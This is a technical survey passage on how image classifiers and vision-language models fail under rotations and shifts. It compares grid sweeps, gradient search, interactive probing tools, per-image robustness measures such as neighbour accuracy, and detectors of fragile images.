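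The coarse sweep can still miss a band of errors that fits between two neighbouring levels. The model is right at both levels, so the tester has no reason to look between them. If a band 1° wide is equally likely to lie anywhere, a 3° sweep misses it two times out of three. Halving the step to 1.5° cuts that to one in three but nearly doubles the number of tests. Only a mathematical bound on how much the model's scores can change between levels can rule out such a miss.

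The recorded probabilities can help the tester choose where to look. If the true class's probability is 0.9 higher than any other class's at both ends of an interval, that large lead would have to disappear and then return for an error to occur in between. If the lead is only 0.05, a small change is enough, so the tester should run the model at a few levels in between. This is a rule of thumb, because a network's scores can change suddenly. PyTorch's default rotation makes sudden changes more likely because it moves pixels in jumps.

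### Changing the image by hand

Interactive tools replace the search procedure with a person, who changes the image while watching the prediction. *A Visual Approach for Probing Learned Models* (Tagscherer, 2018) describes an early one, and two more followed in 2021.

*VATUN* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for testing image classifiers. The user picks out images that the model tends to confuse, changes one of them, for example by flipping it along either axis, and compares the predictions before and after. The system also highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced each prediction. If a user changes several settings at once and the model makes an error, they have to reset the settings one at a time to find out which caused it.

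Another view shows the overall effect of changing the images of each class, which helps the user tell whether a failure is specific to one picture. Park and colleagues tried the system with three domain experts on an image classification task. A group that small can show how people use such a tool, but not whether the tool finds failures faster or more reliably than an automatic search.

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a web application that shows a three-dimensional scene with a dog or a vehicle. Sliders control more than 20 properties, including the camera's position, the lighting, the background and the object's texture. Each time a user moves a slider, the program renders a new picture and immediately shows the model's five most probable classes. Users can run two models side by side, such as a standard network and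 one trained on images deliberately altered to fool it (adversarial training).

Five machine learning researchers tried Perturber, most of them in video sessions of about an hour. Three of the five are co-authors of the paper, so their praise for the tool counts for little. Their observations about the models are more useful, because other people can check them:

- Three users were surprised by how easily zooming or rotating the object misled the adversarially trained model.
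- Two found the same model highly sensitive to changes in the background.
- One showed that the standard model sometimes switched rapidly between predictions while the dog simply moved across the picture.
- One expected a model trained on painting-like images to cope worse with blur than the standard model, but saw no such difference in the scene.

The rapid switching can mislead bisection and is easy to see with a slider. A search that stops at its first error would record only the first switch.

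Sietzen and colleagues then tested two of these observations on a different network design. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, the standard network was right 22.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs too, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole gap. The researchers also turned four rendered objects to seven angles each and measured how much the scores changed from those at a reference angle. The adversarially trained network's scores changed considerably more for three of the four objects. This supports the users' impression of instability, but scores can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so the test does not measure the number of additional errors.

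A slider also tests angles in steps. If someone drags it through 60° in two seconds and the program updates ten times a second, the predictions are 3° apart, and an error confined to a narrower band may never appear on screen. People also tend to explore where they expect errors. One of the researchers described the task as working out how to break the model, which is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are. After finding a failure by hand, someone still has to run and record a sweep around it to establish where it begins and ends.

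## Rotations of up to 30 degrees: the angles at which each image fails

In a study first released in 2017 and revised in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues tested a range of rotation angles on the whole test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They recorded which angles fool a network on each image, so the results show how common failures are and whether the failing angles form one continuous range.

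One test rotated each image by up to 30° in either direction, using 31 angles spaced 2° apart, including 0°. It also shifted the image by up to about a tenth of its size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet), trying five positions along each axis. This gave 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image, with black pixels filling the empty space. A separate test used only the 31 rotations.

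The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network. The photograph classifiers were residual networks, which have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The standard versions were trained without added rotated images.

### Failing angles with gaps between them

One plot shows the results for 50 random ImageNet images. Each row is an image, each position along the row is an angle, and red marks the angles at which the network is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues describe the failing angles as a highly non-convex set, which means that angles that pass lie between angles that fail. This differs from every image failing beyond some angle, which would make each row clear in the middle and red towards one or both ends. They found the same pattern of failures on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

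Some non-convexity in the set of failing angles is harmless. If an image fails beyond 20° in both directions, the set has a gap around 0°, but the two angles where failure begins still describe it completely. Gaps on one side of 0° cause trouble, as when a network fails at 10°, recovers at 14° and fails again at 26°. The study's plots of the training loss show many separate peaks within the 30° range, the kind of pattern that produces such gaps.

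For an image like this, the breaking point is only the first angle at which it fails, and bisection is unreliable. Even the full row can miss ranges of failing angles narrower than 2°.

### How many settings fool each image

Another plot is based on how many settings an image fails at, regardless of which ones. If the network is wrong at m of the M settings tested on an image, the image's failing share is m/M. For each share p, the curve gives the percentage of images that the network got right when undistorted but that have a failing share of at least p.

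For rotations and shifts of MNIST digits, the curve is at about 10% when p is one fifth, so for roughly one digit in ten, at least 155 of the 775 settings cause an error. The network classified 99.3% of the digits correctly when they were undistorted but only 26.0% correctly at all 775 settings. About 74% of the digits it first got right are therefore misclassified at one or more settings, most of them at fewer than a fifth of the settings.

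If a camera tilts at random, a digit that fails at 1% of angles will rarely be misclassified, while one that fails at 40% often will be. An attacker who can choose the angle needs only one at which the classifier fails, so both digits are equally useful to them.

### Average accuracy and all-levels accuracy

Two numbers summarise a sweep of N images at M levels:

average accuracy = (number of pairs (i, j) with f(T(x_i, θ_j)) = y_i) / (N × M)

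all-levels accuracy = (number of images i with f(T(x_i, θ_j)) = y_i for every j) / N

Average accuracy gives credit for each correct answer. All-levels accuracy gives credit for an image only if the network never fails on it. Engstrom and colleagues estimated the average by drawing angles at random, and computed the all-levels figure from the 31 angles. For rotation alone, the standard networks scored as follows:

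| Dataset | Upright accuracy | Average accuracy | All-levels accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |

The network classifies 28% of MNIST images, 68% of CIFAR-10 images and 31% of ImageNet images correctly when upright but incorrectly at some tested rotation. These figures are the first column minus the last, which works because 0° is among the tested angles.

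The two measures rank the photograph networks in opposite orders. By average accuracy the CIFAR-10 network is ahead by about 7 points, and by all-levels accuracy it is behind by 20. The reason is how the errors are spread. On CIFAR-10 about 25% of answers are wrong but 75% of images have at least one error, so an image with any error fails at about a third of the angles. On ImageNet 32% of answers are wrong and 55% of images have an error, which works out at nearly three fifths of the angles per affected image. Many of those images were wrong before anyone rotated them. (These shares are approximate, since the averages come from random angles.)

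Suppose two classifiers each classify ten images at ten angles and make ten errors, so both have an average accuracy of 90%. All-levels accuracy is also 90% for the first if all its errors are on one image, but zero for the second if it makes one error on each image.

All-levels accuracy also depends on how many levels are tested. Adding angles to a grid can lower it but never raise it, because an image may fail at any added angle, while average accuracy may barely change. The ImageNet figure of 44.98% is therefore an upper limit on the share of images classified correctly at every angle within 30°, and it cannot be compared directly with a figure from a test that used a different number of angles.

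### Why following the gradient misses failures

Testing 775 versions of every image is slow, and researchers who look for damaging changes to individual pixels usually take a faster route. They compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change that most increases the network's error, and take a small step that way. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on the angle and the two shifts:

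1. Choose a random angle and shift.
2. Compute the loss, −ln(p_y), where p_y is the true-class probability.
3. Change the angle and shift slightly in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the permitted range.
4. Repeat for 200 steps.

They compared it with trying every setting on the grid and with a crude method called worst-of-10, which tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. A stronger search lowers the model's accuracy more.

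| Search over rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid, 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps caused errors hardly more often than a single random rotation and shift, and on CIFAR-10 they did so slightly less often. A tester who relied on gradient steps would have reported that 63% of ImageNet photographs withstand these rotations and shifts, but the grid search shows that at most 31% do.

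Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and left–right shift for a few random images from each dataset. The resulting surfaces have many local peaks, many of them low. Gradient search fails because it climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if that peak is low. If the loss is below 0.69, the true class has a probability above 0.5, so the prediction must be right.

Suppose the loss peaks at 0.4 at 8°, drops to 0.1 at 14° and climbs to 2.3 at 22°. A search that starts at 5° and only accepts increases in loss stops at 8°, where the true class still has a probability of 0.67, and finds no error. It can't reach 22°, where the probability is 0.10, because the loss falls in between. A grid search tests 22° regardless of the loss at 14°.

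The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where a small rotation barely changes the loss. The gradient is therefore little help in choosing a direction.

Gradient methods work well on pixel changes, where earlier research found that different starting points lead to similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that local peaks are a serious obstacle for rotations and shifts because these have so few adjustable numbers. A search that can only rotate and shift the image has far fewer ways around a dip in the loss than one that can change every pixel.

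In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) search for the rotation or other geometric change that makes a distorted picture look most like the training data. A single gradient descent can get stuck in this search too. Of the nine search methods they compared, the best overall sampled the range broadly and used the gradient only to refine the best candidate.

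### Do cropped corners explain the errors?

To find out, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on images placed on the larger black canvas described earlier, where rotation cuts nothing off, and then repeated the sweep.

When images were padded to keep the whole picture visible, all-levels accuracy under rotation was 12.44% on CIFAR-10 and 23.81% on ImageNet, down from 24.71% and 44.98% in the ordinary test. Accuracy on upright images was only one or two points lower, so the networks used with padding were not much worse in general. Lost content therefore cannot be the main cause of the errors.

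The black border may itself lower accuracy, though. On ImageNet, all-levels accuracy for shifts alone fell from 60.42% to 28.03% on the canvas, even though shifting an image there neither crops nor tilts it. Perhaps the networks had come to depend on the photograph being in a particular place within its border. On CIFAR-10, however, the canvas raised accuracy for shifts from 66.17% to 83.38%.

A second check fills the black space around the rotated or shifted picture with a mirror image of it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy on random rotations and shifts from 60.76% to 66.42%. With the worst rotation and shift on the grid for each image, it lowered accuracy from 8.08% to 5.37%. So the black corners account for some of the errors at a typical setting, but even without them, almost every image has a setting that the network gets wrong. Mirror filling leaves a seam and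 duplicated content, so the result still differs from a photograph taken with a tilted camera.

### Training on rotated images

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random within the same limits. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a harsher version, called worst-of-10 training. Each time an image comes up, the program draws ten random settings, runs the network on all ten resulting images and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. The table gives all-levels accuracy for rotation alone.

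| Dataset | Standard training | Random rotations and shifts | Worst-of-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.98% | 98.23% | 98.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.71% | 76.33% | 81.82% |
| ImageNet | 44.98% | 47.25% | 61.06% |

Training on randomly rotated images nearly solves the problem for digits and helps greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it gained about two points, but upright accuracy fell by ten, from 75.96% to 65.96%. That network did better on randomly rotated photographs (69.28%) than on upright ones, possibly because few of its training images lacked black corners. Worst-of-10 training avoided the loss, with an upright accuracy of 76.14%. Widening the training range to 40° made little difference.

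Part of what these networks learn is specific to how the program fills the corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations with black corners kept 59.87% accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts when the corners were black, but only 40.55% when they were mirrored. Training with mirrored corners gave 53.95% with mirrored corners and 41.46% with black ones. Alternating between the two gave 52.60% and 56.95%. A network that does well on artificially rotated test images may therefore do less well on real tilted photographs, which have neither kind of corner.

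Training against small pixel changes does not help with rotation. Networks trained this way had an all-levels accuracy of 72.03% on MNIST and 20.98% on CIFAR-10, close to the results for standard networks.

Another remedy, applied after training, is to classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the image and output the most common answer. Adding this vote to worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy against the full grid from 52.76% to 56.45%. Voting is useful mainly for networks that already tolerate rotation. The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies the rotated copies poorly, so voting cut its accuracy on undistorted images from 92.62% to 80.37%.

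*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* builds on the same setup. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's outputs for an image x and a transformed copy x′ differ:

total loss = loss + λ × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f stands for the raw scores rather than the predicted class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Compared with earlier training methods, penalties of this type cut the worst-case error on CIFAR-10 by about 20% in relative terms, without extra computation. Networks trained with them also did better than networks with rotation symmetry built into their layers. Even with x′ drawn at random, the penalised network matched one given ordinary worst-case training, using a fraction of the computation.

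### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary pretrained classifiers still handle rotation poorly. Lindner and colleagues tested two on SI-Score, a benchmark that pastes rotated ImageNet objects onto various backgrounds. A ResNet-50 got 48.0% right, and a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches, got 38.8%. Some of those errors may come from the pasted backgrounds. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid on different pictures, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show whether classifiers have improved since 2017.

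Undoing the rotation before classification recovers part of the loss. Lindner and colleagues' method raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 60.7% when it used a score that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images. With a score based on the classifier's raw outputs, accuracy reached only 48.3%, practically no gain. This fits the earlier experiment with digits and decision trees, in which the orientation classified with the highest confidence was often the wrong one.

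In that experiment, unnecessary rotations also caused the classifier to misclassify many upright digits. To reduce these errors, Lindner and colleagues add a gate, so the system rotates an image only if the image's score marks it as unusual, and keeps the new orientation only if the score improves. The gate preserves most of the accuracy on ordinary images, but the tester has to choose the gate's threshold using a separate set of examples.

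*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) compares un-rotation with training on rotated images, using eight orientations 45° apart. Accuracy was 72.1% with un-rotation, 72% with training and 73.2% with both. Un-rotation is therefore an alternative when the classifier can't be retrained, though it requires extra computation for every image. Combining the two methods adds little, which suggests that they mostly fix the same errors.

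Other researchers change the network itself. A transformer usually learns a fixed code that marks each image patch's position. Santomauro and colleagues tested a code computed from how similar the patches are to one another. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a small rotation changes this code by at most a constant times the angle. In their tests on networks trained on upright images, this code worked better than the learned one when images were rotated, especially at small and moderate angles. The proof doesn't limit changes in the predicted class, so it can't guarantee a correct answer at any particular angle.

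A redesign has come much closer to fully solving the problem for shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports all-levels accuracy on a 13 × 13 grid of shifts. Two standard transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy in relative terms, while the redesigned versions lost about 2% and less than 1%. The test did not include rotation.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, train on far more varied images than the classifiers above, but rotation still changes their answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) rotated pictures by 30° each way, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers, and 15% of the images had a changed answer at one or both angles. The figures were 8% and 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 16% and 27% for Phi-3.5-Vision, a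 smaller open model.

These pairs of numbers resemble average and all-levels accuracy, but they compare each answer with the model's original answer instead of the true one, so a change from wrong to right counts as instability. They also cover only two angles, which give a model far fewer chances to fail than 31. The correct answer to some questions depends on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. When Rosenfeld and colleagues turned images through the full circle in steps of 30°, these questions were the most affected, but the answers to a considerable number of others changed too.

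If a model's answer changes when an image is altered, its answer on the original image is more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered 79% of the original questions correctly. On the images where its answer stayed the same under every visual change, including rotation, shifts and added text, it was right 88% of the time.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured accuracy against the true answers. Flipping images top to bottom lowered the accuracy of nine open models by an average of 10.3 percentage points on a general test of visual understanding, a larger drop than 39 of 42 other distortions caused at their highest strength. This is only indirect evidence about rotation, because a flip also mirrors the image and can change the right answer to a question about position.

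These models are better at naming an object than at judging how it has been rotated. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six models an image together with a copy rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. Given seven options, the models named the main object correctly at least 94.5% of the time, even in sketches. But they always saw the upright image too, so the result does not show that they would recognise the rotated copy alone.

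The same models then had to decide whether the second picture was a rotation of the first. On photographs, GPT-5.2 got 99.5% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Printed letters were harder. For rotations from 10° to 90°, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true matches and Gemini 79%.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how similar an image's internal features stay as it rotates, using four of the image encoders that such models rely on. Similarity fell as the angle increased for familiar letters, but for characters from less common scripts it sometimes rose again at larger angles. This partial recovery could leave gaps in the set of angles at which an image fails, although similar features do not guarantee the same answer.

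A model that could tell how far a picture had been rotated could in principle correct for it. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a picture had been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. On 300 photographs, GPT-4o was right for 99% of the upright pictures and 93% of the upside-down ones, but for only 69% at 90° and 19% at 270°. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also couldn't reliably tell 90° from 270°, whereas human evaluators on a smaller set averaged over 97% at every orientation. Taking a vote among a model's answers for several further rotations of the same picture helped weaker models considerably, but it takes several model calls per picture and requires knowing the possible angles in advance.

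## Strong and weak images in the same test set

A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies two photographs of birds when they are upright. When the photographs are rotated, it labels the first bird an airplane at one angle, a cat at another and a dog at a third, but it still classifies the second correctly at all the same angles. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, use this pair to introduce a measure of how fragile each image is. They then try to detect fragile images without knowing their labels.

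### Neighbour accuracy

Zhong and colleagues make m randomly distorted copies of an image x, which they call its neighbours, and count how many of the whole group the network gets right:

neighbour accuracy(x) = (number of correct answers on x and its m copies) / (m + 1)

If the network is right on the original and on four of five copies, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. If it is right on one copy and nothing else, the accuracy is 1/6, or 17%. An image is strong if it scores above a chosen cut-off and weak if it scores below. The study uses cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.50. The first bird scores 0.49, which 25 correct answers out of 51 would give, and the second scores 1.

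Each copy combines a random rotation of up to 30° in either direction with random shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, the same ranges Engstrom and colleagues used. Besides CIFAR-10, the study covers SVHN (house-number digits from Google Street View) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). On each dataset, it tests a ResNet, a wider ResNet and VGG (an older design without shortcut connections).

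Across the three networks, 42% of CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.75 and 20% score below 0.50. The figures for training images are only slightly lower, at 40% and 16%, so a network can be fragile even on an image it was trained on. The table shows the ResNet's results, with the last column calculated from the counts the study reports for its detectors.

| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on distorted copies | Images below 0.75 |
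|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 68.5% | about 51% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 78.9% | about 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5% | 63.0% | about 65% |

The ResNet misclassifies only 10.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images, so at least 40% of the test images are weak even though the network classifies the originals correctly. Fashion-MNIST has the most weak images despite high accuracy on the originals. This may be partly because Zhong and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 2 pixels but left the other two training sets unchanged.

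Neighbour accuracy measured on random copies is an estimate. With 50 copies, the number Zhong and colleagues chose, an image whose true neighbour accuracy is 0.75 will usually score between 0.63 and 0.87, so the labels "strong" and "weak" are unreliable near the cut-off. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measured something similar, the share of noisy copies that the model classifies the same way as the original image. They needed about 10,000 copies per image to get a stable estimate.

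### Near the border between classes

To find out where weak images lie, Zhong and colleagues took the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises the picture just before the network scores the classes. They defined the centre of a class as the median of these lists over its images, and calculated a ratio for each image:

r = (distance to the centre of its own class) / (distance to the nearest centre of another class)

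A ratio near 0 means the image is deep inside its class, and a ratio of 1 means it is equally far from two centres. For the wider ResNet on CIFAR-10, images with a neighbour accuracy below 0.50 had an average ratio of 0.955, compared with 0.584 for the rest. The gap was at least moderate in all but one combination of dataset, network and cut-off.

For random noise, this pattern has a simple explanation. With two classes and a straight boundary between them, Han and colleagues' measure reduces to

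share of copies that keep the answer = Φ(d / σ)

where d is the distance from the image to the boundary, σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image one σ from the boundary keeps its answer in 84% of copies, and an image two σ away keeps it in 98%.

Rotation moves an image along one particular curve, which may run towards the classifier's decision boundary or alongside it. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows with small examples that images equally far from the boundary can differ in robustness if the changes they are likely to undergo point in different directions. So an image's distance to the boundary is a useful hint about how far it can be rotated, but it cannot replace testing the image at a range of angles.

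The network also spreads its answers on a weak image over more classes. Zhong and colleagues measure this with the Simpson index, where p_k is the share of copies that the network assigns to class k:

λ = p_1² + … + p_K²

If the classifier gives all copies the same class, λ is 1. If five pictures split 3–2 between two classes, λ is 0.52, and if they split 2–2–1 among three, it is 0.36. λ rises with neighbour accuracy, and the rank correlation between them is at least 0.85 for every combination of dataset and network.

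Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic. If the network gets a share a of the copies right and there are ten classes, λ must lie between a² + (1 − a)²/9 and a² + (1 − a)². That range is 0.81 to 0.82 at a = 0.9, and 0.57 to 0.63 at a = 0.75. As long as most copies are right, λ nearly determines the neighbour accuracy, and the tester can compute λ without a label. At a = 0.5 the range widens to 0.28–0.50, so λ is a much less precise guide to the accuracy.

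### Two detectors

Zhong and colleagues built two programs that sort unlabelled images into strong and weak. DeepRobust-W reads the network's internal features:

1. Make distorted copies of every training image, run the network on them and compute each image's neighbour accuracy.
2. Label each training image strong or weak according to the cut-off.
3. Train a small second network to predict that label from the features of the undistorted image.
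4. For a new image, extract the features and let the second network decide.

The method needs the training data and access to the classifier's internals, but for each new image it needs only one run of the classifier and no distorted copies.

DeepRobust-B needs only the classifier's answers:

1. Make 15 randomly distorted copies of the new image.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and compute λ from the predicted classes.
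3. Call the image strong if λ is above a threshold, and weak otherwise.

Fifteen copies were enough for λ to track neighbour accuracy well, and processing them took about half a millisecond per image. The threshold is the highest λ found among weak images with known labels. If this rule is applied literally, a single image can make it fail. A labelled image whose copies all get the same wrong class has a λ of 1, which would raise the threshold to 1 and leave no image classed as strong. DeepRobust-B raised few false alarms in the tests, so this evidently did not happen there, but a threshold that tolerates a few exceptions would be better.

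With a cut-off of 0.75, DeepRobust-W reached an average F1 of 0.77 and DeepRobust-B reached 0.97. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged images that are weak and recall is the share of weak images that get flagged. With a cut-off of 0.50, the averages fell to 0.61 and 0.73. The arithmetic above predicts this kind of drop for DeepRobust-B.

Zhong and colleagues also tested DeepRobust-W on networks that steer a simulated car, adding rain and fog to the road scenes. Its average F1 was 0.58. DeepRobust-B cannot be used on these networks because two predicted steering angles are almost never exactly equal.

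### Certainty as a detector of weak images

A detector that flags every image on which the network's certainty is low would need much less computation. The table compares it with the others for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a cut-off of 0.75.

| Detector | Images flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty alone | 1,424 | 86% | 24% | 0.376 |
| DeepRobust-W | 4,608 | 83% | 75% | 0.79 |
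| DeepRobust-B | 4,971 | 95% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Random choice | 4,608 | 51% | 46% | 0.49 |

Images that the network classifies with low certainty are nearly always weak, but selecting images by low certainty misses three quarters of the weak ones. The network classifies many of those correctly and with high certainty when they are upright. Han and colleagues also found that certainty was a poor substitute for their measure.

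The F1 figures exaggerate the difference between Certainty and the other detectors. Certainty flagged fewer than a third as many images as they did, because of where Zhong and colleagues set its threshold. Its F1 is lower than that of random choice, and lower than the 0.67 that comes from flagging every image in the test set. A fairer comparison would let each detector flag the same number of images. DeepRobust-B would probably still beat Certainty, since its precision is higher even with more than three times as many images flagged, but DeepRobust-W might not beat it by much.

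The ranking reverses when the task is to find undistorted images that the network gets wrong. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild distortions, including a 2° rotation, and recorded how many left the predicted class unchanged. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a correct prediction above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, certainty averaged 0.876 and the share of unchanged answers averaged 0.700. Among predictions with a certainty of at least 0.90, the share of unchanged answers scored 0.508, about the same as guessing.

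Kalita and Singh prove a limit that helps to explain this. Let γ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in raw score, and let Δ be the list of changes that a distortion makes to all the raw scores. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of that list (the square root of the sum of its squares). With a lead of 3, the scores must move by at least 2.1. In their tests, mild distortions moved the scores of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, so the lead mostly decided which answers changed, and the undistorted picture already gives the lead.

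A rotation of 30° can move the scores much further than one of 2°, which is probably why the lead on the upright picture predicts neighbour accuracy so poorly. Stronger distortions do not help to find existing errors. When Kalita and Singh strengthened all six distortions on another group of networks, their score based on changes in label and certainty fell from 0.903 to 0.755, while certainty stayed at 0.920. A tester should therefore look at certainty first to judge whether the present answer is right, and distort the picture to find out whether that answer would change under a tilt.

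### Copies that agree on the wrong class

DeepRobust-B does not use the label, so it gives a bird image a λ of 1 whether the network classifies all 15 copies as "bird" or all 15 as "airplane", even though the neighbour accuracy is 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. Partial agreement has the same problem, since λ is 0.77 whether the network classifies 13 copies as "bird" and 2 as "airplane" or the reverse.

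This blind spot is small on CIFAR-10. DeepRobust-B missed about 360 of the ResNet's roughly 5,100 weak images in total, so at most about 360 can be of this kind. It can be much larger on other datasets. Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans in four classes, one of them drusen, small deposits under the retina. A ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on the rest were as stable as its other answers. A detector based on agreement would have labelled most of the drusen scans strong.

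An imbalance in the data caused part of the trouble. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans, and the networks seldom predicted it. Adjusting the scores for the difference raised the share of recognised drusen scans from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the networks tested. (The 2° rotation left these tiny scans unchanged, so the stability here is to noise, blur and the other distortions.)

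Vision-language models also tend to repeat their mistakes when an image is rotated. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on rotated copies of pictures it had already answered questions about. Where its first answer was wrong, it stayed wrong on 2,416 rotated copies and became right on 262. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement among a model's answers does not certify that they are correct. A tester with a labelled test set can avoid this problem by computing neighbour accuracy directly.

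### One score, different breaking points

Neighbour accuracy doesn't show which angles cause errors. Suppose a network fails on one image at every angle beyond 22.5° in either direction, and on another only between 2° and 17° clockwise. Each fails over 15° of the 60° range, so with enough randomly rotated copies both have a neighbour accuracy of 0.75. But the first image has a breaking point of 22.5° and the second has one of 2°. A camera that tilts by at most 5° would cause no errors on the first image but could cause them on the second.

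The score also depends on the range tested. If the tester limits rotation to 15° either way, the first image's score rises to 1 and the second's falls to 0.57. Each copy in the study combines a rotation with two shifts, so a low score does not show which of them caused the errors.

Saving the angle and shifts of every copy would recover some of this information, but random angles can still miss a narrow range where the classifier fails. Neighbour accuracy is more useful for choosing which images to test more thoroughly. A tester with 10,000 images can rank them by neighbour accuracy and run full sweeps on the weakest.

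### Does the weakness belong to the image or the network?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that robustness seems to be an intrinsic property of the image. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of their networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many images score close to 1 on every network, and their agreement doesn't show whether networks also agree on weak images. A difference of less than 0.2 can still mean a score of 0.62 instead of 0.80. The detector counts also imply that about 51% of CIFAR-10 test images are weak for the ResNet but only 36% for VGG, so at least 14% of the test set is weak for one network and strong for the other.

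*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement on ImageNet. For each architecture, the paper looks at the collection of undistorted images that a standard network gets wrong but an adversarially trained one gets right. A ResNet-50's collection had 2,140 of 50,000 images. Of all the images in two different architectures' collections, typically less than 15% were in both. Cropping 2% from the edges of the images and enlarging them again removed 738 images from the ResNet-50's collection and added 873. The definition lowers the overlap because it leaves out every image that both kinds of network get wrong. Even so, the crop shows that an error on one photograph can depend on details far too small to matter to a person.

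Properties of the picture also matter. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, predict which images are easy to attack without running a classifier on them. They outline the main object, apply a filter that responds to edges and texture, add up the strength of the response inside the outline, and divide by the area of the whole picture. Small objects and faint textures give low scores. Adversarial noise attacks on the lowest-scoring 10% of ImageNet images succeeded, on average, 13 percentage points more often than attacks on randomly chosen images. The attacks were designed on one network and used against eight others, so the effect is not specific to one model. But a 13-point difference leaves much of the variation between images unexplained, and a classifier that noise easily causes to misclassify a small object may still recognize that object after a rotation.

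Other difficulties lie in how a photograph relates to the rest of the dataset. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, rate each CIFAR-10 image in three ways:

- For people, they count how many of about 50 annotators disagreed with the official label.
- For the data, they look up the training images with the most similar pixels and take the share that have a different label.
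- For the network, they find the layer from which the most similar training images point consistently to its final answer. A late layer means a hard image.

The network misclassified some images that were easy on all three measures. One was an airplane seen directly from the side, which hid its wings and made it resemble a ship. Others were a truck without its cabin and a ship with a red stripe, a colour more common on trucks. The images that were hard only for the network included airplanes with vapour trails. It apparently mistook the trails for a bird's neck or legs, or for the branch the bird was sitting on.

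*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) finds that vision models' internal features for an image are most alike when many of the models give it the same label. This similarity tracks how hard the image is for models more closely than how people perceive it.

Larger models also have weak images. Wani and colleagues shifted, cropped, rescaled and rotated images and added text to them, then measured the share of images for which at least one change altered the model's answer. The share was 38% for Qwen3-VL-2B, 48% for the 4B version and 40% for the 8B version, although the two larger versions answered more of the original questions correctly. For Gemma 3, another open model family, the share rose from 47% at 4 billion parameters to 67% at 12 billion.

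## Rotation, shift and scale together: the smallest combined change that alters the label

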